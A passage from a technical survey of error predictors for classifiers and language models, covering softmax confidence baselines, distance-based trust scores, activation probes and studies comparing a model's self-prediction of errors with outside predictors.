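If an error predictor finds a fault that can be fixed, it may seem better to fix the model. Gollakota and colleagues tend toward this view in discussing networks with two output heads, one for the answer and one for the expected loss. If the loss head estimates the loss clearly better than the answer head does, that is evidence that the answer head could be improved, so the loss head should ideally be redundant by the end of training. It may still be useful during training, by showing where the answer head is miscalibrated.

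Repairing the model can also improve its answers. If the model is right on only 40% of some group in a two-class problem, an error predictor would lead the system to withhold its answers for that group, whereas a repaired model would switch them and be right 60% of the time. The same repair can serve users who care about different losses, as a bank and a regulator may, while each would need its own loss predictor. Gollakota and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a single multicalibrated model can estimate loss nearly as well as the best loss predictor in a given class, for an infinite family of losses.

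Often, though, repairing the model isn't practical. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may see only its outputs, and retraining a large network to fix one subgroup is expensive. Some models have no confidence estimate to repair. For example, the outlines that Segment Anything draws around objects in images don't come with a probability of being right, so a separate module predicts how well each outline overlaps the true object.

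When there are many classes, correcting the model's probabilities also takes more information than training an error predictor. In a two-class problem, knowing how often the answer is wrong is enough to correct the probabilities, because when one class is wrong the other must be right. With twelve possible diagnoses, a record of which of the model's diagnoses were wrong is enough to train an error predictor, but correcting all twelve probabilities also requires knowing the right diagnosis in those cases.

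The two can differ little in practice, because a correction computed outside a frozen model and used only to decide which outputs to release is an error predictor. The theorem is more useful as a warning about how much to expect from a separate predictor. Estimating a base model's errors better than the model itself does is about as hard as finding a subgroup where its probabilities are off, and a well-trained model may have few such subgroups that are easy to find.

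### How hard the baseline is to beat

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including CT slices of abdominal organs, chest X-rays and photographs of retinas. The scores included ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, and a trust score based on distances to training examples. No score beat softmax confidence consistently across the datasets. Ensembles improved accuracy (from 90.2% to 92.1% on the organ images) but did not reliably rank errors better.

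Every base model in the comparison had the same architecture and the same dropout during training, so a score could not look better merely because it came with a better-regularised classifier. However, the researchers trained only ConfidNet's layers on top of the frozen network and left out the fine-tuning stage, which had produced its entire gain on CIFAR-100. The breast-ultrasound dataset also has only 780 images, a fifth of them for testing, so small differences there mean little. The result is good evidence against expecting an easy gain, but it does not rule out a gain from ConfidNet with fine-tuning.

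Rabanser and Papernot trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 80% of the training images. They used the other 20% to train a small network to predict from ResNet-18's penultimate-layer activations whether ResNet-18 would misclassify an image. They tracked the predictor's advantage over the model's own confidence as the base model trained. The advantage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, but it grew substantially on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, and temperature scaling did not remove the gain. When the base model was an ensemble of five networks, the advantage stayed near zero on all three datasets.

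This fits the idea that harder tasks leave more for a second model to find. But the advantage is measured in squared error, so a predictor can gain it by correcting the overall level of confidence without getting better at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. The gain remained after temperature scaling, which corrects uniform overconfidence, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. An AUROC comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from better ranking.

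By contrast, Franc and colleagues report that learned scores can consistently outperform common baselines. One of their methods regresses the base model's loss, and another minimises a smooth approximation of AURC. With unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor, both rank inputs correctly for any base model. Their tests included tasks other than ordinary classification, such as predicting ordered grades.

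A further complication is that softmax confidence itself is sometimes badly broken in ways that are cheap to fix. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best method uses only the raw class scores. It subtracts the mean score from each, which gives numbers a₁ to a_K, and divides the largest of these by

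(|a₁|^m + … + |a_K|^m)^(1/m)

Only the exponent m has to be fitted, and fewer than 500 labelled images are enough to choose it by minimising AURC. The predicted class doesn't change.

The method clearly improved on softmax confidence for 58 of the classifiers and not for the other 26. The table shows one classifier of each kind. Its measure is a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. (The five outputs that illustrated AURC earlier would score (0.197 − 0.13)/(0.4 − 0.13), or about 0.25.)

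| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax confidence, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax confidence, temperature fitted to minimise AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest raw scores | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest normalised raw score | 0.169 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is much more accurate than the other model, but no cut-off on its softmax confidence could bring its error rate below 5%. With the normalised score, it reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. A single temperature achieved most of that improvement when the researchers fitted it to improve ranking rather than calibration, so temperature scaling can reorder far more outputs than Rabanser and Papernot's argument implies. On VGG16, the normalised score was slightly worse than softmax confidence, and Cattelan and Silva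 keep softmax confidence in such cases.

They trace the fault to underconfidence. Some classifiers spread too much probability over classes that are almost certainly wrong, and all the successful repairs give more weight to the largest raw scores. They suspect the cause is training techniques that soften definite labels, but they had not confirmed this. After the repairs, a classifier's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

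Cattelan and Silva also cite Feng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that some of the leading methods for training a classifier jointly with a confidence output gave better results when that output was discarded after training and softmax confidence was used instead.

An error predictor that beats plain softmax confidence on a network like EfficientNet-V2-XL may therefore have learned only what a single fitted number could supply. The fair comparison is with the repaired confidence, fitted on the same labelled data. ConfidNet's published gains probably can't be explained this way, because its base model for the CIFAR tests was also a VGG-16, and these repairs didn't improve that architecture's confidence on ImageNet.

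## Trust scores from distances to filtered training data

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed an error predictor called the *trust score*. It measures whether a new input lies among training examples of the class the network outputs or among examples of another class, which softmax confidence doesn't show. The score is a ratio of two distances to labelled data, with no weights to train. It needs only the output from the base model, so a hospital could use it on a model whose workings it can't inspect.

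### Computing the score

The first step removes outliers from each class. It computes every training point's k-nearest-neighbour radius, which is the radius of the smallest ball centred on the point that contains k points of its class, counting the point itself. A point with a large radius has few neighbours of its class nearby. The step then drops the fraction α of each class with the largest radii.

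The second step scores a new input x. If the base model outputs class h, then

trust score = (distance from x to the nearest remaining point of any other class) / (distance from x to the nearest remaining point of class h)

Below 1, another class is closer than the one the base model chose.

Suppose a base model uses two measurements to decide between diagnoses A and B. The training data contain five patients with A, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 1), and four with B, at (6, 0), (7, 0), (6, 1) and (7, 1). Let k be 3 and α be 0.2. The first four A patients each have a radius of 1, but the one at (5, 1) has a radius of about 4.1, so the filter drops that patient. It drops no B patients, because a fifth of four is less than one.

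A new patient has measurements (4, 1), and the base model outputs A. The nearest B patient is 2 away, at (6, 1), and the nearest remaining A patient is 3 away, at (1, 1). The trust score is 2/3, or about 0.67, which is low and casts doubt on the diagnosis. Without the filter, the nearest A patient would be the outlier at (5, 1), which is 1 away and may have the wrong label, and the score would be high, at 2.

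Jiang and colleagues fixed k at 10 and chose α by cross-validation, and found that neither setting mattered much.

### What a high or low score implies

The *Bayes-optimal classifier* outputs the most probable class for each input, so no classifier using the same inputs makes fewer errors. Jiang and colleagues prove a link between this classifier and the trust score. Their proof assumes that, for some margin γ, class i is more probable than class j at x whenever the distance from x to the dense region of class i is less than (1 − γ) times the distance from x to the dense region of class j.

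Given enough training data, a score below about 1 − γ then implies, with high probability, that the base model's output differs from the Bayes-optimal one, and a score above about 1/(1 − γ) implies that the two agree. With γ = 0.2, these limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and a score between them supports neither conclusion. The limits are approximate because the dense regions are estimates. If an estimated region is off by at most ε, each distance in the ratio is also off by at most ε.

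The result holds for all base models at once, but only under the theorem's assumption, which fails if the distances come from a representation in which neighbours often belong to different classes.

A prediction can also match the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. Suppose 60% of patients with certain measurements have A and 40% have B. The Bayes-optimal output is A, which is wrong for 40% of these patients, and a high trust score does not flag those errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim only that the score can identify "an unreasonable decision", not misclassification in general. An accurate softmax confidence would be 0.6 for these patients, which reflects the 40% error rate. Because the two scores detect different kinds of error, there is good reason to combine them.

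### Why dimension matters

The estimated regions improve as the training set grows, but slowly in high dimensions. If the density falls off linearly at the edge of a region, the bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training points and D is the number of dimensions (at least 2). Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and over a trillion times as much in 20.

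Real data often vary in fewer ways than they have coordinates. Photographs of an object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels, but the angle alone determines each picture, so they lie along a curve in pixel space. A smooth curve or surface like this is called a manifold. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the rate depends on d instead of D, even if d and the manifold's shape are unknown. This remains true if some training points are noise scattered through the whole space, provided α exceeds the share of noise.

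### Results on tables and images

Jiang and colleagues split each of five small tabular datasets in half, computed trust scores from one half and tested them on the other, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The base models were neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. The trust score picked out both right and wrong outputs more precisely than the models' own confidence. It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes, calculated without the base model's output. On a small dataset of digits, its lead over confidence shrank as the researchers trained the network to higher accuracy.

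The image results were much weaker. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the score gave little or no improvement over softmax confidence, and the researchers call CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". They measured distances between activations from the last layers, sometimes after compressing them to 20 dimensions. They report that later layers generally worked better than earlier ones, although the layers they tested on images gave similar results. They also set α to 0 for these datasets, so their theorem does not cover this version.

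Corbière and colleagues included the trust score in their 2019 comparison. The table gives AUPR-Error in percent.

| Data | Base model | Softmax confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | perceptron with one hidden layer | 37.70 | 52.18 |
| MNIST | small convolutional network | 35.05 | 35.88 |
| SVHN | small convolutional network | 48.18 | 43.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 45.36 | 38.10 |
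| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 71.99 | 66.82 |
| CamVid | SegNet | 48.53 | 20.42 |

The trust score has a large lead only for the perceptron, and part of that lead may be luck, since softmax confidence did much better on the perceptron in later runs. For the convolutional network on the same digits, the trust score's AUROC was slightly below that of softmax confidence. The CamVid figure isn't a fair test, because every training pixel is a potential neighbour and the researchers could search only a small random sample of them.

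Corbière and colleagues suspect that distances lose their meaning in high dimensions. For example, if every coordinate is an independent normal variable, the distance between two random points typically varies by about 52% of its average in two dimensions, but by only 3% in 512. The nearest point of the right class is then hardly closer than the nearest point of a wrong one, so most ratios are close to 1.

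The number of dimensions probably isn't the whole explanation, because compressing the activations to 20 dimensions didn't help. The activations also come from the base model. When the model mistakes a cat for a dog, its last layers have usually placed the image near training images of dogs, so a score based on those layers repeats the mistake.

### Inputs far from every class

The ratio of two distances doesn't show how large either distance is. In the table, filtering removes none of the patients from the earlier example, and the base model outputs A for each new input.

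| New input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |
| (−2, 1) | 2 | 8 | 4.00 |
| (−94, 1) | 94 | 100 | 1.06 |
| (4, 101) | 100.04 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

Suppose the patient at (−2, 1) has a third disease that the base model cannot predict. This patient is farther from every A patient than any two A patients are from each other, but still scores 4, the same as the patient at (2, 1). Very distant inputs score close to 1 because their distances to the two classes are nearly equal, so a cut-off of 1.25 withholds them.

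The misleading scores occur at intermediate distances. Every A patient is within 6 of a B patient, so an input's distance to B is at most 6 more than its distance to A. Its score for A therefore can't exceed 1 + 6/(distance to A), so it can reach 2 only within 6 of class A. In general, the zone of misleadingly high scores is about as wide as the gaps between classes, so it is wider when the classes are farther apart.

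In many dimensions, random noise pulls trust scores toward 1, because it moves an input roughly at right angles to the directions of the training points and so adds about the same amount to every squared distance. For example, noise of length 10 changes distances of 2 and 8 to 10.2 and 12.8, which lowers a score of 4 to 1.26. If the two distances are swapped, a score of 0.25 rises to 0.80. A cut-off chosen on clean data therefore withholds a different share of outputs when inputs are noisy. A correct output on a noisy input can also score below a wrong output on a clean one.

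Jiang and colleagues suggested using trust scores to monitor for distribution shift, but did not test this. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Delaney, Greene and Keane trained a network on MNIST digits and gave it pictures of clothes. The network often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. The clothes had significantly lower trust scores than the digits. Inputs flagged by a separate outlier detector had an average score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest. The flagged inputs' average was close to 1, as the ratio should be far from the training data. But clothes are very unlike digits, and an average doesn't show how many individual pictures scored high.

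### Learning how to weigh the neighbours

The trust score applies a fixed formula to one neighbour from each of two classes. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the formula with a small trained network, NeighborAgg. For a new input, NeighborAgg finds the K nearest training points in every class and converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d), which gives C × K similarities for C classes. It multiplies the similarities by one weight matrix, multiplies the base model's class probabilities by another, and combines the results in a further layer. It outputs new class probabilities, and the confidence score is the new probability of the class that the base model chose.

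NeighborAgg is trained on validation data to predict the correct class, not whether the base model failed. It is therefore a corrected classifier, but its probabilities are used only to check the base model's answers. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the tests.

| Data | Base model | Softmax confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | logistic regression | 85.28 | 95.75 | 99.08 |
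| Letter recognition | random forest | 93.94 | 90.96 | 96.45 |
| Credit-card default | logistic regression | 65.19 | 61.61 | 67.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network | 83.72 | 86.98 | 87.52 |

On the letters data, the trust score beats a logistic regression's confidence by ten points but loses to a random forest's. The neighbours are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how much the base model has missed. This may also explain why the trust score beats softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 here but lost to it in tests by Corbière and colleagues, who used a different network.

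NeighborAgg learns from extra labelled data, which alone could explain its lead. To check this, Xiong and colleagues trained a version on the same data using only the base model's probabilities as input, and the full method did better on all seven tabular datasets. On one of them, satellite images of land, classes with larger weights on neighbours tended to have smaller weights on the base model's probabilities (correlation −0.90).

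Because exp(−d) depends on absolute distance, NeighborAgg distinguishes distances of 2 and 8 from distances of 94 and 100. Its scores can still be unreliable far from the training data. When every distance is large, all the similarities are nearly zero, and the score depends only on the base model's probabilities, which may be 99% for a shirt mistaken for an eight. Validation data from the same source as the training set contain almost no such inputs, so training doesn't lower their scores. Xiong and colleagues note that an input far from all classes is probably out-of-distribution, but they tested error prediction only on data from the same source.

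### Neighbours in current embeddings

The original ratio is still used alongside softmax confidence. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) applies both to classifiers that output a list of classes. The list contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on average over all inputs, but omits it much more often when the classifier is confidently wrong. Adjusting the lists by both confidence and trust score generally made their reliability more even across inputs. On photographs of skin conditions, it also made reliability more even across skin types, without using skin-type labels.

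Other recent work measures distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that large pretrained models compute from their inputs. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) forecast the errors of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". They average the embeddings of 16 labelled images from each class to get a prototype for that class. The confidence score is CLIP's softmax confidence plus the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype of the class CLIP chose. The score does not use a ratio of distances, so an image far from that prototype gets a low similarity even if all the other prototypes are farther away.

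Over ten datasets, the average AUROC was 82.20% for softmax confidence, 77.15% for the similarity alone and 86.98% for the sum. These figures use prototypes computed with DINOv2, a separate image model. With CLIP's own image embeddings, the sum averaged 84.71%, which fits the idea that a second representation helps where the base model's own representation repeats its mistakes. The better choice of embeddings varies by dataset, though. On photographs of car models, CLIP's gave 83.67%, while DINOv2's gave 82.05%, barely above softmax confidence.

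The choice of space mattered even more in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026), which is about models that predict how cells respond to changes in their genes. The paper used the distance from a predicted response to the nearest training response as a confidence score. Distance between embeddings of the gene changes was a weaker score in all 12 configurations, with a rank correlation 0.48 lower on average. The size of the predicted response, which requires no neighbours, did about as well as the distance between responses.

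The labelled images that Dong and colleagues use for prototypes can also improve CLIP's answers. Adding the similarities to all the prototypes to CLIP's class probabilities raised average accuracy from 63.63% to 76.33%. AUROC fell to 84.31%, but AURC improved from 0.168 to 0.112, so a hospital with such images should probably use them to correct diagnoses as well as score them.

They also tested the score on variants of ImageNet, such as sketches. With prototypes made from labelled sketches, AUROC rose from 80.74% for softmax confidence to 84.35%. Those prototypes require labels from the new setting, but prototypes made only from ordinary ImageNet photographs also gave the best overall results on the variants. On Waterbirds, however, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the gain narrowed when the prototypes came from the biased training images instead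 of the test data.

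## Predicting errors from a network's internal activations

A trust score needs only the base model's output and some labelled data. A hospital that runs the diagnostic network on its own machines can also record the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes. In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) call error predictors meta-models and divide them into *black-box* meta-models, which take only the base model's final class probabilities as input, and *white-box* meta-models, which also take the activations of the inner layers. Softmax confidence is the simplest black-box score. ConfidNet is white-box by this definition, but it starts from the penultimate layer alone, whereas Chen and colleagues use every layer.

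### A probe at every layer

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a network's internal activations. Alain and Bengio proposed probes in 2016 to study what each layer represents. Chen and colleagues attached them to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

The base model stays frozen throughout. For the activations xᵢ of layer i, the probe computes

ŷᵢ = softmax(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

and training adjusts Wᵢ and bᵢ so that ŷᵢ predicts the correct class of the image. At this stage nothing predicts errors. There are 17 probes with ten outputs each, so every image yields 170 numbers. A second classifier takes these numbers and learns from failure labels to output the probability that the base model is right.

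Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of second classifier, logistic regression and gradient boosting. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the 170 numbers and converts it to a probability. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, so it can also use combinations of scores, such as a high score in one layer and a low score in another.

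For each image, every probe's outputs are sorted by the base model's ranking of the classes, so the first number from each layer is that layer's probability for the class the base model chose. Suppose the base model outputs the same probabilities for two photographs, with 0.8 for "deer", but the middle-layer probes give "deer" 0.7 on the first photograph and only 0.2 on the second, where they rank "horse" first. A black-box meta-model has to give both outputs the same score, but a white-box one can score the second lower.

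The base model trained on 30,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the probes and the second classifier trained on another 10,000, and the last 10,000 were used for tuning. The final test used the standard 10,000 test images. Unlike ConfidNet, the meta-model learns from images that the base model hasn't trained on. The smaller training set lowered the base model's accuracy from about 92.5% to 90.4%.

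### Clean labels, noisy labels and unfamiliar images

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave wrong labels to a random 30% of the training images, as might happen with crowdsourced labels, and left the test labels correct. The base model's accuracy fell to 77.4%. They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 alone and on a mixture with CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's, so every output on a CIFAR-100 image is wrong. The table gives AUROC.

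| Error predictor | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Clean labels, CIFAR-100 mixed in | Noisy labels, CIFAR-100 mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Black-box, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Black-box, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| White-box, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| White-box, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

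With clean labels, the inner layers added nothing. The white-box logistic regression even did worse than softmax confidence, and the researchers couldn't find out why. With noisy labels, the boosted white-box predictor scored 0.88, compared with 0.74 for softmax confidence. Boosting on the final probabilities alone scored 0.80, so the probes of the inner layers added eight of the 14 points.

It may seem odd that a meta-model can learn from failure labels computed with so many wrong class labels. When the base model is right, the noisy label agrees with it 70% of the time. When it is wrong, the noisy label agrees only if the random replacement happens to be the class it chose, which has a probability of 0.3/9, or about 3.3%. If r is the true chance that an output is right, the training data show a success rate of

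0.7r + 0.033(1 − r) = 0.033 + 0.667r

The probability that an output is labeled right rises with r, the probability that it is right. Given enough data, a predictor fitted to the noisy labels therefore ranks outputs in the same order as one fitted to correct labels, but its scores are too low. For example, an output that is certainly right gets a score of 0.7 instead of 1.

To find out where the gain came from, Chen and colleagues measured how much the boosted trees relied on each of the 170 numbers. With clean labels, the trees relied mostly on the last layer's scores for the two leading classes. A high top score and a wide gap to the second class usually mean the base model is right. With noisy labels, the trees made almost no use of the last layer and relied on layers 12 to 16, especially layer 16.

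A likely reason is that training on wrong labels affects the last layer most directly, because that layer has to reproduce them. The probes are simple linear maps fitted to other images, so they can't easily memorise individual wrong labels, and the noise largely averages out. If the middle-layer probes predict "horse" and the output is "deer", the disagreement suggests that the damaged last layer is wrong. In an undamaged network, the last layer already makes good use of the earlier ones, so disagreement adds little to its own confidence. Chen and colleagues conjecture something similar. A newly trained probe on layer 16 may also be a better classifier than the damaged output layer, in which case the hospital should use the probe for diagnoses. Testing the confidence of that one probe would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

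On images from new classes, white-box boosting and softmax confidence again tie at 0.89 with clean labels, so access to the inner layers doesn't by itself help with unfamiliar images. With noisy labels, white-box boosting again leads, 0.84 to 0.72.

Chen and colleagues argue that their predictor is also more robust to the shift. They set each predictor's cut-off to accept 70% of the correct outputs. On CIFAR-10 alone, 95% of the outputs that the white-box predictor accepted were correct, falling to 71% with CIFAR-100 mixed in. For softmax confidence, the figure fell further, from 87% to 54%. If the mixture contains 10,000 images from each set, these figures imply that the white-box predictor accepted about 19% of the unfamiliar images and softmax confidence about 38%. The white-box predictor was better both before and after the shift, but its AUROC fell by 0.04 and that of softmax confidence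 by only 0.02, so by that measure the shift affected it more.

### Probes that run before a language model answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes a list of activations, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt can forecast an error before the model starts its answer, so a system could send the question straight to a stronger model or a person.

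Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested such a probe on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The base model, the fairly small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, failed the unit tests on 266 of them at its first attempt. Di Cicco compressed the model's activations (2,560 per token in each layer), fitted a logistic regression to predict which attempts would pass, and used only training tasks to choose among the last eight layers. The average AUROC over 50 random splits of the tasks was 0.881.

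Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might partly have measured how long the task description was. Di Cicco checked this by *residualising*, which means removing from each activation whatever a chosen variable can predict. If h is one of the 2,560 activations and n is the number of tokens in the prompt, a regression on the training tasks finds the straight line a + bn that best predicts h, and the probe then trains on

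h′ = h − (a + bn)

If an activation averages 0.5 plus 0.1 for every hundred tokens, the fitted line predicts 0.9 for a 400-token prompt. Subtracting that prediction from an actual activation of 1.2 leaves 0.3. After this step, no activation has a linear relation to prompt length in the training tasks. The AUROC dropped to 0.842, still far above 0.657.

Residualising in this way removes only the linear effect of length, so a nonlinear relation could remain. But Di Cicco also fitted three kinds of nonlinear model to length alone, and none scored above 0.657, so length can't account for most of the probe's success. The reported margin of ±0.008 on the 0.881 understates the uncertainty for new tasks, because it reflects only different splits of the same 444 tasks.

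A probe could also pick up cues other than length from a task description. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with a linear model that uses only the words in the prompt, giving more weight to rare ones. On LiveCodeBench, both predicted whether at least one of five attempts at a task would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the word model 0.86, compared with 0.64 for length. A code probe that passes a check on length may therefore still depend heavily on the topic or wording of the task. The gap between the probe and the word model was larger in mathematics, where they scored 0.84 and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

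Probes of this kind got worse as the model did more reasoning before its answer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning level from low to high on mathematics problems, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because the outcome depends more on text the model hasn't yet written. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high level, but when the probes predicted success rates on competition problems, the nonlinear probe's performance fell more than the linear one's.

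Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a model's errors on factual questions can be predicted from the question alone. They encoded each question with a 22.7-million-parameter sentence encoder, which is too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on the encodings to predict the errors of Llama-3-8B. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. Some subjects are harder for Llama than others, and it can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing, so the chance of an error depends a lot on the question's subject and form.

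On ParaRel, one of these datasets, the encoder scored 0.83 and a predictor using Llama's hidden states scored 0.89. Seo and colleagues then put different subjects in the training and test sets, so that predictors could no longer rely on the subject. The encoder's score fell to 0.58 and the hidden-state predictor's to 0.70, which roughly doubled the gap. Seo and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's awareness of what it knows. That conclusion is too strong, because a larger encoder might extract more from the same questions.

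### Own activations against outside predictors

A fairer comparison uses an outside model of similar size. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own errors and each other's on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table gives the AUROC scores.

| Predictor | Model whose errors it forecasts | Question only | Question and answer |
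|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictor could read the answer, Qwen forecast Llama's errors much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, which lets it check Llama's. When the predictor saw only the question, that advantage mostly disappeared, and neither model clearly forecast its own errors better than the other model did. Averaged over the two target models, self-prediction scored 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 3,500 test questions.

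A single error predictor, based on Qwen3-8B and trained on the past successes and failures of eight models, forecast Llama3.1-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B alone. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to predict its own errors (0.867 against 0.835). The shared predictor had roughly eight times as many training examples as each single-model predictor. That is a real advantage of pooling, but it makes the comparison a poor test of self-knowledge. On Phi-3-mini, which was absent from its training data, the shared predictor scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a single-model predictor.

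Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these can hide self-knowledge, because models tend to fail on the same questions. They trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer. To forecast Llama-3.1-8B's errors, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and another on Gemma-2-9B's activations for the same questions. Over whole test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Across three factual datasets and four models, their AUROC differed from that of the best outside model's probe by −0.014 to +0.021.

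The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on Gemma's activations can forecast Llama's errors fairly well by forecasting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own activations now led by 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and led less consistently on a third, Mintaka. They had no lead in mathematics, and on one dataset of school problems the other model's activations were usually better.

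The lead on factual questions was absent in the early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onward. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that whether a model answers a factual question correctly depends on what that model has memorised, which an outside model can't infer from the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it.

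The selection of questions makes the outside probe look worse than it would in use. When Gemma is right and Llama is wrong, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed misleads a probe that uses them to predict Llama's errors. The lead of the probe on Llama's own activations is still evidence of information specific to one model, because without such information the outside probe would not be misled. But a hospital can't tell in advance which questions two models will disagree on, and it would gain little over all questions by using the model's own activations instead of a good outside model's.

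Comparing several answers to the same question also removes the effect of shared difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) does this with Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times on every token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. On a second set of puzzles, simple measures of difficulty combined with token confidence did about as well as the probe. However, the probe scored a right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same puzzle 74% of the time. This figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because it comes from only 73 pairs. A separate language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the visible text.

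Activations from an outside model, one that did not write the answer, predict errors well once there is a full answer to read. *Grounding Probes* (2026) ran linear probes on four models as they read answers that other models had written from supplied documents. The probes detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the reading model. Asking the same models directly whether the answer contained such errors gave at most 0.728. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a smaller outside model's activations were as good as or better than the writer's own at locating where a false passage begins, but only with a method that scores the whole token sequence jointly. With simpler methods, the writer's own activations did slightly better.

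Studies also disagree about whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour beyond errors. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, mostly in simple settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour or each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

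The base model's output probabilities may predict its errors better than its activations do. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence beat activation probes at detecting false answers in every model it tested above 410 million parameters, though the probes worked before the first token of the answer. Seo and colleagues found the reverse on ParaRel, where the hidden states scored 0.89 and Llama's confidence in its first answer token scored 0.71. When they asked the model to answer in one word and tested it on new subjects, confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.73 to 0.70.

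## The shortage of training errors

An error predictor learns from examples of the base model's errors, and an accurate base model provides few. A network that is 99.9% accurate on its 50,000 training images makes only 50 errors on them. Even a small predictor can memorise those 50 images without learning anything that applies to new ones, since a single dense layer from 512 activations to 512 units has over 262,000 weights. The predictor can also reach a low loss without distinguishing errors from correct outputs. If it gives every output a 0.999 probability of being correct, its average cross-entropy is about 0.008, close to the ideal value of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case nearly as lopsided, in which the base model estimates distances in street scenes and only 0.2%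 of its outputs on the training set counted as wrong.

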